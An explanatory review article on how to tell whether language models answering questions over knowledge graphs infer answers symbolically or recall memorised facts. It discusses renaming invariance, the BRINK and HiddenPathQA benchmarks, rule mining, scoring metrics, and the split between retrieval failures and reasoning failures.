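# Do language models reason symbolically over structured data or recall memorised facts, and how can the two be told apart?

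## What would count as symbolic reasoning over structured data?

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Structured data is information in a fixed form, such as the rows of a table, the records of a database, or the linked facts of a knowledge graph. Developers now connect the two so that people can ask questions in ordinary English and get answers based on the data. When the model answers correctly, it may have worked out the answer from the data it was given, or it may have recalled it from training text containing the same facts. Symbolic reasoning usually means reasoning that depends only on the form of the facts and rules, not on prior knowledge about the names in them.

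### A family of numbers

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each linking a subject to an object by a named relation. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example (Inception, director, Christopher Nolan). Subjects and objects are called entities. An entity usually has a label, which is its ordinary name, and an ID, which is a string that distinguishes it from everything else in the database. Public databases publish their official IDs, so these may appear in a model's training data. An opaque ID is a random number that carries no information about the entity.

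In the small graph below, all the people have opaque IDs. It comes from the BRINK benchmark of Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*

- fatherOf(139, 14): 139 is the father of 14.
- uncleOf(205, 14): 205 is an uncle of 14.
- brotherOf(139, 205): 139 and 205 are brothers.

The question is "Who is 139's brother?" The brotherOf triple settles it. It is direct evidence, a single stored fact that states the answer, and a system that finds it has only to read off 205. (The full family graph gives 139 three more brothers, so 205 is one right answer among four.)

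Now delete the brotherOf triple. The answer has to come from the other two facts, by way of the child they share. The path runs from 139 to 14 and from 14 to 205, which makes two steps, or hops, and a question of this kind is a multi-hop question. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search for a connection between concepts through a chain of intermediate ones, and here 14 is the intermediate. The step also needs a rule:

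fatherOf(X, Z) ∧ uncleOf(Y, Z) ⇒ brotherOf(X, Y)

The sign ∧ means "and", and the letters stand for any entities. A rule of this form, with one or more conditions on the left and a single conclusion on the right, is called a Horn rule.

The conclusion is plausible but does not strictly follow, because the uncle may be on the mother's side, in which case 205 is 139's brother-in-law. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues allow for this: under their definition, a rule's conclusion only has to be likely. They extracted their rules from the graphs with a program that counts how often the conclusion is recorded when the conditions are, and they set the threshold for this proportion at 0.3. This threshold is less lax than it sounds, because many true conclusions are missing from an incomplete graph and count as misses. However, a model that declines to name 205 because the uncle might be maternal is marked wrong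 even though its logic is sound. "Symbolic inference" in this literature therefore has to cover plausible rules as well as strict deduction.

A model can also answer from recall if the data uses real names. It could not have learned who 139's brother is from general reading, because 139 exists only in this data. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues use the question of who Justin Bieber's brother is. A graph may state that he is Jaxon Bieber, or it may hold only the parent and child links from which a system could infer it. A model that learned the fact in training can give the same answer without using the graph.

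### Invariance under renaming

Database theory has had a criterion for this since 1980. Chandra and Harel (1980), in *Computable Queries for Relational Data Bases*, asked which queries on a database are reasonable ones, and required that a query treat the elements of the data as "uninterpreted objects". If two databases differ only in what their elements are called, the answers may differ only in the same way. Let G be the graph, q the question, and π a renaming that gives every entity a new name and never gives two entities the same one. Then

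answer(π(G), π(q)) = π(answer(G, q))

Renaming everything and then asking the question (the left side) must give the same result as asking first and then renaming the answer (the right side). Suppose π turns 139 into 7, 14 into 52 and 205 into 88. The graph now contains fatherOf(7, 52) and uncleOf(88, 52), and the question becomes "Who is 7's brother?" A system that answered 205 before must now answer 88.

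Chandra and Harel's "consistency criterion" later became known as genericity, as Surinx, Van den Bussche and Virtema recount. The part on *Expressiveness and Complexity* in Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu's database textbook explains that a query may name some constants explicitly, and that renaming them only in the data changes what the query does. If 139 becomes 7 in the graph but stays 139 in the question, the question refers to no one or to the wrong person.

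The textbook also concludes that a generic query cannot distinguish between two entities that the data do not distinguish. If 14 had a second uncle, 206, with exactly the same recorded relations as 205, a symbolic reasoner would have to name both men as brothers of 139, or neither. A model that named only one would be using something other than the facts, perhaps only the order of the triples in its input.

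A question can legitimately depend on what the data mean. Chandra and Harel's example is "the names of the youngest employees", which fails their basic criterion because the database has no relation that orders ages. If the ages were replaced with arbitrary symbols, nobody could answer it. One remedy, which Surinx and colleagues describe for a query that uses "less than or equal to", is to include the ordering among the relations that a renaming must preserve. *On the generic information capacity of relational schemas* (2026) sets separate conditions for values and identifiers. Some values may stay fixed, but the mapping must stay intact under any reshuffling of the identifiers. For a knowledge graph, this suggests renaming the people but leaving dates and quantities unchanged wherever the question depends on them.

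Relation names raise a harder problem. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the criterion to language models by asking whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises. They then rename the things or the properties throughout. "All social media applications have chat features or video features" becomes a sentence about objects with properties P, Q and R, TikTok becomes *a*, and the answer should not change. Renaming the properties is fair there because the premises contain the rule. The family question doesn't state its rule, and the knowledge that an uncle is often a parent's brother comes from the word "uncle". If uncleOf is renamed r7, the two remaining triples no longer have any bearing on brothers, unless the rest of the graph holds enough examples to work out the pattern afresh.

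Invariance under a fair renaming is necessary for symbolic inference but far from sufficient. If a system's answers change, it has relied on something besides form. But a program that always replies "nobody" is also invariant, and so is one that names everyone who shares a neighbour with 139. That crude rule happens to give 205 here, but it would also give 14's mother if she were in the graph. Looking up the brotherOf triple is invariant too, so renaming can distinguish use of the graph from recall but not inference from lookup. To distinguish inference from lookup, an experimenter has to delete the direct evidence and then check the answers against the truth.

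*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) measures this in two ways, by how much a model's predictions shift under changes that preserve the logic and by how far they depart from the inference rule itself. The "nobody" program's predictions never shift, but they break the rule. A milder version of this mismatch occurs in real models. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia excerpts with twelve questions each and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones of the same type. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and by 3.4 for the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ranking the two by the size of the loss would put Llama ahead, even though it answered 76.9% of the questions on the fictitious versions correctly and Sonnet answered 92.3%.

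### Three things that "memorised" can mean

Papers in this field often conclude that a model "relies on memorisation". This phrase conflates three sources of success that renaming affects differently.

One is recalled facts about particular entities, such as who Justin Bieber's brother is. Current models store many such facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of them. But the same models could not recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without intermediate thinking and were asked in varied wordings and in both directions. A familiar name in the data therefore lets a model draw on many stored facts, though not reliably, and replacing the name with an opaque ID prevents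 this.

General knowledge of relations and types, such as what an uncle is or that every politician is a person, should be considered separately. *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks* (2025) distinguishes this hierarchical knowledge from lexical knowledge, which links a label to its official ID (the Moon is Q405 in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph), and from topological knowledge of how the entities in a particular graph connect. If the relations keep their names, a model can still use what it knows about uncles after every person's name is replaced with a number. It would be odd to count this against the model, since a human reader who infers that 205 is the brother uses the same knowledge. Opaque IDs do make some of this knowledge unusable, though, because a reader can guess that "Annie Hall" is a person or a film but can't tell what type of thing 5297 is.

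A model may also have memorised test items. Nwadike and colleagues separate two forms of contamination, in which a test leaks into training data. In test-data contamination, the model has seen the test questions themselves, or near copies. In task contamination, it has seen the benchmark's training examples, and enough practice on one kind of question can reduce a reasoning problem to something like "muscle memory". The worry predates current language models. *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (2017) describes a simple baseline as "not reasoning but memorizing all the pairs" of question and answer entities. A model trained on the benchmark's published files could recall even 139's brother this way, but a fresh random numbering would prevent that.

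A model can answer test questions from recalled facts even when those questions were kept out of its training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, with every search tool switched off and four attempts at each question, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, a set of hard questions meant to require long web searches. The model could have done this without any test questions in its training data, because broad knowledge of the world can be enough.

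### A question of degree

A model can also combine recall and inference in a single answer. If the family graph uses real names, a model might read the fatherOf triple in its input, recall from training who the child's uncle is, and apply the rule to the two facts. Calderon and colleagues found facts that models could not reproduce directly but could give after thinking. One explanation they offer is that the models inferred these facts from other stored facts, though their test may also have missed some facts that were already stored. This is partly why a closed-book score, from a model that answers without the data, is limited evidence of memorisation. For graph questions, *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) states that this score alone can neither confirm nor rule out memorisation.

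*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) scores how well each answer is grounded in the graph. An answer gets a full mark if it comes entirely from operations on the graph, half a mark if the graph supplies only partial results, such as a list of candidates, and the model settles the answer from its own knowledge, and no mark if the model answers without graph evidence. The half mark is a convention, but a middle category of some kind is hard to avoid.

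The *MemoReason* results are consistent with this. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the names, all nine models did worse with fictitious entities, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. If the models had been reciting memorised facts instead of reasoning, their wrong answers should often have been the real-world ones, but only 1.0–3.2% were. Familiar content evidently helps a model reason without supplying the answer, though Tighidet and colleagues do not claim to know how.

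The size of the effect depends on the task. In that experiment, scores fell by 1.4 to 7.2 points on arithmetic questions and by 7.4 to 15.7 points on non-numerical inference questions. Markowitz and colleagues, testing models from 2024, found an overall difference of just 0.2% when they replaced country names with invented ones. They put 200 triples from a graph in the model's input and asked about only those triples, for example how many relations of a given type a country had. Knowing how many countries France borders doesn't help when the triples include only some of the borders, so recall was of little use even with the real names.

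### Retriever and reader

Most knowledge graphs are too large to fit into a model's input. The version of Wikidata in BRINK, for example, has over 20 million triples. The usual system therefore works in two stages. First, a retriever starts from the entity in the question, here 139, and selects triples or paths that look relevant. The system then writes these out as text, most often one triple per line, and the language model reads them along with the question and produces an answer. Markowitz and colleagues found that the choice of text format could change overall scores by as much as 17.5 points.

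The two-hop question shows how the stages differ. The triple fatherOf(139, 14) is easy to find because it mentions 139. The triple uncleOf(205, 14) doesn't mention 139, so the retriever has to go through 14 and then select this fact over everything else recorded about 14. If it fails, the model doesn't receive the triple and cannot make the inference, however well it reasons. Some retrievers choose facts by similarity of wording, and others use a language model to choose where to search next, so replacing names with numbers may disrupt the search as well as the reading. A lower final score does not show which of the two got worse.

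A user asking about famous people or well-known films may not care whether a right answer came from the graph or from training. The difference matters a good deal with private data, because a model has no memory of a hospital's or company's records to draw on, so a score that depends partly on recall of public data overstates how well the system will do on private data. New data raise the same problem. *LiveBrowseComp* consists of 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before its construction. Without search, every system scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort on both. Changed data can be worse, since the recalled fact was once true. If a company has replaced its chief executive and the graph has been updated, a model that relies on recall will give the old name, and the wording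 of its answer won't show that it ignored the record.

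## What happens when entity names are replaced by meaningless IDs?

Zhou and colleagues built BRINK, the benchmark that contains the family of numbers, to test whether question-answering systems can infer facts that have been removed from the graph. They also had six systems answer questions in three versions, with the entities shown as opaque IDs, official IDs or ordinary labels, and the systems scored clearly higher with labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models depend more on memorised facts than on symbolic reasoning. This may well be true of the systems tested, but labels can also raise scores without any recall of the answer, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

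Earlier benchmarks were poorly suited to this question. WebQSP, ComplexWebQuestions and GrailQA, three widely used question sets, include only questions that a formal query could answer from the reference graph, so the facts that state the answer are always present and a system can score well just by finding them. Some researchers made the task harder by deleting triples from the graph. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, deleted them at random or along the paths between the question's entity and the answer.

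Such a deletion can remove every route to the answer. If uncleOf(205, 14) and brotherOf(139, 205) are both deleted, nothing in the small family graph links 205 to anyone, so a wrong answer is not evidence of poor reasoning. *MissDiag* (2026) notes more generally that a lower score on an incomplete graph can mix the effects of missing evidence, the system's response to it and the evaluation protocol. Even so, *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) tests systems on graphs with critical triples deleted at random, at levels of 20% and 40%.

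### Deleting the answer but keeping the facts that imply it

Zhou and colleagues first used AMIE3, a program that searches a knowledge graph for Horn rules, to find the rules. It starts with a conclusion, such as brotherOf(X, Y), adds conditions one at a time, and drops any version that accounts for too few of the known cases. The conditions must connect with each other and with the conclusion, so AMIE3 can't produce a rule that predicts one person's birthplace from where somebody else died. A rule could have up to three parts, including the conclusion, in the family graph and up to four in the other graphs.

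AMIE3 scores a rule with three numbers. One example is the rule that a child's father and uncle are brothers. In a made-up graph with 16 brotherOf triples, ten pairs of men meet the rule's conditions, and the graph records brotherOf for four of those pairs.

- Support is the number of cases in which the graph contains both the conditions and the conclusion. Here it is 4.
- Head coverage is support divided by the number of triples that have the conclusion's relation, which is 4/16, or 0.25. (The "head" of a rule is its conclusion.)
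- Confidence is support divided by the number of cases that meet the conditions, which is 4/10, or 0.4.

This rule would pass, since Zhou and colleagues required a head coverage of at least 0.1 and a confidence of at least 0.3. They tried confidence thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6 before settling on 0.3, and report that lower values let in unreliable rules while higher ones skewed the selection towards certain relations. Some of the rule's six misses may be true brothers missing from the record, so AMIE3 also offers a more forgiving measure called PCA confidence. It uses the "partial completeness assumption" that a graph which lists any of a person's brothers lists all of them, so a miss counts against the rule only if the graph records at least one brother for the father. If three of the six misses concern fathers with no recorded brother, PCA confidence is 4/7, or 0.57, which is above the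 benchmark's threshold of 0.4.

For each rule, they then took up to 30 instances whose conditions and conclusion were all in the graph, and deleted only the conclusion. They did not delete any fact that another chosen instance needed as a condition. Because each deleted fact was in the original graph, the expected answer is correct according to that graph even where the rule is weak.

GPT-4 turned each deleted triple into a question about one of its two entities, chosen at random, with the other as the answer. Zhou and colleagues capped how often any one answer could occur, because a few well-connected entities would otherwise have been the answer to a large share of the questions. Without a cap, a system could do well on questions about film budgets by always replying "United States Dollar", without inferring anything or remembering the film. They then looked up all the correct answers to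 each question in the full graph, so the answer key lists four brothers for 139 although the question came from a single deleted triple.

| Graph | Content | Triples | Deleted | Rules | Questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Synthetic family relations | 17,615 | 1,830 | 145 | 2,165 | 198 |
| FB15k-237 | People, places and organisations from Freebase, a public knowledge graph | 204,087 | 5,904 | 1,066 | 5,449 | 540 |
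| Wikidata5m | People, places, organisations and events from Wikidata | 20,510,107 | 32,101 | 235 | 34,651 | 3,465 |

Some rules chain two or three facts together, but a symmetry rule only swaps the two entities of a triple, so the method can leave the answer in the remaining data. In one example from the paper, the deleted triple is spouse(Penelope Wilton, Ian Holm), the surviving one is spouse(Ian Holm, Penelope Wilton), and the question is "Who is Ian Holm's spouse?" The surviving triple states the answer, so the question needs only a lookup. Symmetry accounts for 27 of the 1,066 rules for FB15k-237 and 19 of the 235 for Wikidata5m, so the flaw is probably small.

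### Scoring a set of answers

A system may return several answers, and the benchmark scores them as a set. Suppose a system names 138, 2973 and 14 as the brothers of 139, and the right answers are 205, 138, 2973 and 2974. Two of the system's three answers are right, so its precision is 2/3. It found two of the four brothers, so its recall is 1/2. ("Recall" is the standard name for this score and has nothing to do with a model's memory.) The F1 score combines the two measures as twice the number of answers the system got right, divided by the number it gave plus the number of right answers, which is 4/7 or 0.57 here.

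Two further measures are simple yes-or-no counts. Hits@Any is the share of questions for which at least one answer is right, and this system gets credit for that. Hits@Hard is the share for which the system names the "hard" answer, meaning the one whose triple Zhou and colleagues deleted. That answer is 205, which the system missed. Their main measure of reasoning divides one by the other:

Hard Hits Rate = Hits@Hard / Hits@Any

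If a system gives at least one right answer on 60 of 100 questions, and gives the hard answer on 15 of those 60, its Hard Hits Rate is 15/60, or 0.25.

The Hard Hits Rate has a drawback for questions with several answers. After the deletion, the graph may still explicitly list 138, 2973 and 2974 as brothers of 139. A system asked "Who is 139's brother?" can reasonably report those three and stop, but this lowers its Hard Hits Rate as much as trying the inference and failing.

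Zhou and colleagues also matched answers more strictly. They found that the published code of several earlier systems counted an output as correct if it contained the right name, so "not Barack Obama" would pass when the answer was Barack Obama. This test would be even less reliable with numbers, because 139 contains 39. BRINK instead splits the output into separate answers, removes punctuation and articles, and compares each answer whole.

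### Six systems without the direct evidence

All six systems combine a language model with some way of searching the graph:

- Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) has a language model propose sequences of relations as a plan, finds paths in the graph that fit the plan, and has the model answer from them.
- GNN-RAG uses a graph neural network, which passes information between connected entities, to pick candidate answers. The language model then reads the shortest paths to those candidates.
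- G-Retriever selects a connected piece of the graph by the similarity of its text to the question.
- Plan-on-Graph (PoG) has the language model divide the question into sub-goals, explore paths, and correct its course when a path looks wrong.
- Think-on-Graph (ToG) has the language model search outwards from the question's entity, keeping only the most promising paths at each step.
- StructGPT gives the language model functions for extracting facts, which it can use repeatedly.

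RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever were trained separately on each graph's training questions. RoG and G-Retriever used LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from 2023. PoG, ToG and StructGPT were not trained on the benchmark and used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from the same period.

When the direct evidence was removed, Hits@Any and F1 fell in most cases, and the Hard Hits Rate fell markedly for every system on every graph. G-Retriever scored low on Hits@Any and F1 with or without the deleted facts. The paper shows most of these results as charts, but it gives figures for two systems under the older, lenient scoring. RoG's score for correct answers fell from 69.5% to 63.0%, and its F1 fell from 44.0% to 33.2%. PoG's score for correct answers fell from 57.6% to 45.3%, and its F1 fell from 30.2% to 18.6%.

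The Hard Hits Rate of trained systems fell less than that of untrained ones such as PoG and ToG. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on incomplete graphs taught the trained systems to use indirect paths. Part of the difference may instead come from overlap between the training and test questions. As the table above shows, the family graph has 2,165 questions but only 1,830 deleted triples, so at least 335 questions must share a deleted triple with another question, and Wikidata5m has a similar excess. Because the questions were split randomly into training and test sets, a trained system may sometimes have practised on the same fact it later had to infer. On symmetry rules in FB15k-237, the untrained PoG did better than RoG once the evidence was removed, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a sign that training had overfitted RoG to other patterns.

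### Random IDs, official IDs and labels

All of these runs used opaque IDs, BRINK's default. To compare kinds of name, Zhou and colleagues ran the systems on FB15k-237 and Wikidata5m with each entity given a random number, an official ID such as /m/02mjmr (Barack Obama in Freebase), or its ordinary label. They did not include the synthetic Family graph. They made the comparison both with and without the direct evidence.

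F1 was consistently higher with labels than with either kind of ID. The paper shows the scores only in a chart, and its text calls the improvement significant without giving figures. Official IDs did about as well as random ones, although a model that had learned which ID belongs to which entity could in principle have translated /m/02mjmr into Barack Obama and used the name to complete the task. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models treat such IDs as opaque unless the label is given as well. The result is weak evidence of whether a model has memorised the IDs, because a model can know a mapping and still fail to use it during another task.

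Labels also helped when the graph was complete, where a single stored triple contains the answer and no inference is needed. Part of the loss with opaque IDs must therefore come from something other than inference. If labels mainly helped a model recall facts it could not infer, they should help more after the triple is deleted than before. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss this difference, which is the gain from labels on the incomplete graph minus the gain on the complete one.

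A closed-book run, in which the model answers without the graph, would have helped too. If the model still names the right currency for *Annie Hall*, then recall is at least a possible source of its answer when the graph is present. Zhou and colleagues report no such run on BRINK. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, which is about a different method, compares seven systems, one of which is a language model without retrieval.

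The paper describes separate training for each graph but not for each naming scheme, so it is also unclear which of the three kinds of name the trained systems were trained on. A model trained on numbers and tested on words, or the reverse, would be at a disadvantage unrelated to memory. The untrained systems don't have this problem.

### What labels do besides prompting recall

Labels also help a system to search. G-Retriever depends on textual similarity, and a question about mortgages in New York City resembles a triple about Manhattan more than one about 8312. Replacing names with IDs removes information from systems that let a language model choose where to go next, too. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure on a question about the source of the estimated number of mortgages in New York City. The useful path runs through Manhattan to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development,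 but the retriever returned a path from the city through "Phone Number" to Pace University, and the model answered "Pace University". A reader can tell from the names which path is more promising, but if numbers replaced them, only the relation names would offer any guidance.

These systems fail most often at search. Zhou and colleagues classed about 70% of errors, averaged over graphs and systems, as retrieval failures, where the system had found no path that supported the answer. The rest were reasoning failures, where it had found such a path and still answered wrongly. In September 2026, *Explore-over-Graph* reported that gaps in retrieval also accounted for most of the remaining errors in its own method, which it tested with six language models. Wrong selections by the language model accounted for fewer. Neither analysis compares errors with and without names, so names may have helped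 mostly at the reading stage. But an experiment in which most errors arise before the model has the facts is weak evidence about how it reasons over them.

The division isn't exact, because choosing a path can take reasoning. A system that looks for an uncle when the question asks about a brother has to connect the two relations. In ToG and PoG, the same language model chooses the path and writes the final answer. Some of the 70% could reasonably count as failures of inference.

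Labels can also help a model rule out absurd answers. In the Ian Holm example, the retriever found the right triple but also returned paths from his fellow award nominees to their types of union, and the model answered "Marriage". Zhou and colleagues print the names in their examples for the reader's benefit, but the benchmark shows the model numbers by default. If this run followed the default, the model had to choose between the number for Penelope Wilton and the number for marriage. The relation names should still have been enough to decide, but seeing the word "Marriage" would have made the mistake much less likely. A model that rejects "Marriage" because a marriage is not a person is using general knowledge about types, not recalling who Ian Holm's spouse is.

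### The same models with the path supplied

The best evidence against a broad reading of the paper's conclusion is in its appendix. To check that their questions were answerable, Zhou and colleagues gave language models the surviving facts that imply each answer, along with the rule that connects them. This is a gold-path condition, where the models don't have to find the facts themselves, but here they also get the rule. The scores are the share of questions on which the model named the deleted answer.

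| Graph | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Wikidata5m | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The appendix doesn't specify the kind of identifier used in this check. The identifiers were probably random numbers, because the paper uses those unless it gives a reason not to, and it gives none here. If they were labels, recall might have contributed to the results for FB15k-237 and Wikidata5m. It could hardly have contributed to the results for Family, because the people in that graph are synthetic, and GPT-3.5-turbo still scored 0.88 on it.

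The model behind three of the six systems could usually apply a stated rule to facts about unfamiliar entities. This fits the definition of symbolic inference fairly well, though the condition removes much of the difficulty because the model didn't have to find the facts, ignore irrelevant ones, or work out which rule applied. It was also less accurate than a program, which would apply a supplied rule correctly every time. The conclusion that these systems rely on memory more than on symbolic reasoning may describe their behaviour when left to search a graph, but it is too strong as a claim about what the models can do.

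The models are also old by now. GPT-4o, from 2024, already improved on GPT-3.5-turbo by 3 to 8 percentage points in the check above. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) tested ToG, one of the same systems, with GPT-5.2 on three other sets of questions over incomplete graphs. ToG answered 58.6%, 59.2% and 70.2% correctly, so the task is evidently still not easy for it even with a much stronger model. But those sets are not BRINK, and the scores don't show whether the gap between labels and numbers has narrowed.

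### A rule that supports only a guess

Many of the rules are no doubt stronger than the minimum confidence of 0.3, but the low threshold also allows weak rules, and a system that followed one consistently could lose precision. In the made-up graph above, a system that applied the brother rule to all ten pairs would produce four answers that the graph records and six that it doesn't. BRINK takes its answer key from the full graph, so it would mark all six as wrong, including any true brothers missing from the graph.

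With labels, a model can sometimes identify cases where the rule should not apply. If it has stored facts about the family in question, those may include which uncles are on the mother's side. Using such facts would produce the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found, with higher F1 for labels than for numbers. But the model would be combining the graph with stored knowledge, which is what most people would want it to do with a rule that is often wrong.

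The paper's other examples are similar. In the benchmark, three facts together suggest that the budget of *Annie Hall* was in US dollars: the film's country is the United States, the United States contains New York, and New York's economic output is recorded in US dollars. This is a good guess but not a certain one, since a film can have a budget in a foreign currency. In the example from Wikidata5m, the Nokia Lumia 620 phone follows the Lumia 610 and belongs to the series "Nokia Rise", so the 610 should belong to it too. That guess fails whenever a maker starts a new series. A human reader would use general knowledge about films and phones to answer both questions, and would find them much harder if the names were replaced by numbers.

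BRINK removes only part of this knowledge, because it leaves relation names such as fatherOf and filmCountry readable. The scores with opaque IDs therefore measure reasoning over unfamiliar entities and familiar relations, which is easier than reasoning over entirely meaningless symbols.

### Filling the gaps from memory, or searching more widely

Generate-on-Graph (GoG), a 2024 system, is an extreme case because it relies on entity labels by design. When the graph lacks a triple, GoG prompts the language model to generate it. The model may well supply the right fact about a famous person, but it has no facts to recall about an entity identified only as 139. Zhou and colleagues left GoG out of their main comparison because it assumes that entities have text labels and uses dataset-specific prompts, but they adapted it and report the results in an appendix.

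| Measure | Family, complete | Family, incomplete | FB15k-237, complete | FB15k-237, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits@Any | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Hard Hits Rate | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The Family scores show why the Hard Hits Rate is useful despite its drawback. GoG found at least one right answer almost as often after the deletion as before, presumably because most questions still had other answers stated in the graph. Multiplying Hits@Any by the Hard Hits Rate gives the share of all questions on which GoG named the hard answer. That share fell from about 58% to 16% on Family, and from 26% to 5% on FB15k-237.

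Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to GoG's tendency to consult the model's memory when it should follow other paths through the graph. This explanation is convincing given how GoG works, and the result is a fair warning to anyone who wants to use such a system on private records. However, the table does not test the effect of renaming, because it compares complete with incomplete graphs and uses opaque IDs throughout. It has no matching run with labels to show how much GoG could have recovered from memory. Labels would have helped little with this on Family, because it contains no public facts to remember.

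A companion study, *GR-Agent* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), took the opposite approach and improved the search while keeping the names hidden. It used the Family and FB15k-237 questions, again with random numbers in place of names by default, and gave GPT-4o-mini three tools. The first lists all sequences of relations that lead away from an entity, up to a chosen number of steps. From Justin Bieber, two steps yield sequences such as "hasParent, then hasSon". The second fills in the entities, so this sequence leads from Justin to Jeremy to Jaxon Bieber. With the third, the model selects the relevant paths and answers. If it doesn't have enough information to answer, it can go back and search more steps away.

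This design suits opaque IDs because the model chooses among sequences of relations, which still have meaningful names, before it handles any entities. GR-Agent did better than PoG, ToG and StructGPT on both graphs, even though those systems now also used GPT-4o-mini. On FB15k-237 it also did better overall than the trained systems RoG and GNN-RAG. Its Hard Hits Rate there was 63.6% on symmetry rules, against 50.0% for PoG, and 43.5% on hierarchy rules, where one relation implies a broader one. RoG stayed ahead on rules that chain several facts.

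The improvement came without restoring any names, so at least some of the earlier failures on opaque IDs were due to how the systems explored the graph. But better search may not explain all of the improvement. GR-Agent's prompt includes a warning that real graphs are always incomplete and an instruction to combine indirect evidence when no direct triple exists. The other systems kept their original prompts, and some may have done badly because they weren't told to infer answers. Zhou and colleagues did not run GR-Agent with labels, so its results do not show how much of the advantage of real names would remain with better search.

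## Is the loss in finding the facts or in reasoning over them?

GR-Agent's results suggest that part of the difficulty with opaque IDs comes from searching for the facts. To measure how much, one could run the renaming test twice on the same questions, once with a system that has to search and once in the gold-path condition, where the model receives the facts. If renaming lowers the score by 20 points with search and 5 points without it, about 5 points of the drop come from reading the facts and reasoning over them, and the other 15 have some other cause.

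In the two benchmarks that allow this comparison, most or all of the loss disappears once the model has the facts. This is good evidence that models can work with unfamiliar names. But the loss that disappears doesn't measure how much worse the search got, because a model that sees real names can also answer from recall when its search fails. A third benchmark showed almost no loss, mainly because its questions required neither search nor recall.

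### Questions that hide their path

*HiddenPathQA* (Jo and Choi, 2026) contains 1,055 multiple-choice questions whose wording doesn't reveal which relations to follow. One example is "Which condition could Andrew have due to family history?" The path has four hops, from Andrew to his father, to his father's father, to that man's medical condition, and to the class of hereditary disorders. The question names none of these relations, so a system can't find the path by matching words.

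To build the set, they listed 85,320 paths of two to six hops in Wikidata and had GPT-5-mini draft questions for paths that an everyday phrase could summarise. They checked all 7,615 drafts by hand and kept 1,055, rejecting any question that a single stored fact could answer. Each question has five options, the last of which is always "None". The wrong options are mostly of the same type as the right answer and lie close to it in the graph.

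In the renaming test, Jo and Choi replaced entity names with IDs such as E_0321 but kept the names of relations and types, so E_0321 is still labelled as a drug or a disease. They ran Qwen3-32B with reasoning off and GPT-5-mini with reasoning set to minimal, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

In the closed-book condition, the two models answered 63.8–69.1% of the questions correctly with real names and 23.1–25.7% with IDs. Always choosing option "b" would score 26.0%, so the models did no better than chance with IDs. Jo and Choi attribute the success with real names largely to memorised Wikidata content. Memorisation probably explains much of it, but the answer options also give hints. One question is which inherited disorder Luise von der Pfalz might be at risk for, and the options are scarlet fever, gout, leprosy and cystitis. A reader who has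 never heard of Luise can guess gout, because the other three are not inherited diseases. The IDs prevent the models from using this kind of general knowledge as well as any facts about Luise's family.

The table below gives the percentage of right answers for some of the systems Jo and Choi tested. KARPA has the model plan a sequence of relations, then looks for similar sequences in the graph. Jo and Choi's own methods, TieredHolistic and FlatHolistic, show the model whole chains of relations around the starting entity, so that it doesn't have to choose one hop at a time. The model picks some chains, then some of the paths that fit them, and gets the answer options only at the end. TieredHolistic starts with short chains and lengthens them if the model is unsure, while FlatHolistic shows all lengths at once.

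| System | GPT-5-mini, names | GPT-5-mini, IDs | Qwen3-32B, names | Qwen3-32B, IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, direct answer | 66.6 | 25.7 | 63.8 | 25.2 |
| KARPA | 44.3 | 36.0 | 40.1 | 28.0 |
| ToG | 55.1 | 32.4 | 50.2 | 29.0 |
| PoG | 65.7 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 47.3 |
| TieredHolistic | 82.5 | 59.6 | 74.9 | 56.0 |
| FlatHolistic | 74.0 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 56.3 |
| Gold path supplied | 97.9 | 90.1 | 96.5 | 91.7 |

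### Subtracting one loss from the other

The best method on GPT-5-mini was TieredHolistic:

- Loss with search: 82.5 − 59.6 = 22.9 points
- Loss with the gold path: 97.9 − 90.1 = 7.8 points
- Remainder: 22.9 − 7.8 = 15.1 points

Giving the model the right path therefore removes about two thirds of the loss. FlatHolistic, the best method on Qwen3-32B, lost 22.2 points with search and 4.8 with the gold path, so the gold path removed 17.4 points, or 78% of the loss.

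This subtraction makes the doubtful assumption that names matter as much for reading a single correct path as for reading whatever a search returns. After a search, the model may have up to five paths, some irrelevant, and names could help it decide which to use. The gold-path condition removes that choice and may also remove most of the reasoning, because a model can find the answer by matching strings if only one answer option appears on the path. Jo and Choi encouraged such matching in the renamed version of their own methods, where they instructed the model to treat an ID that appears in both a path and an option as direct evidence. The prompts for real names had no such hint, so the loss with search might have been larger if the renamed prompts had also lacked it.

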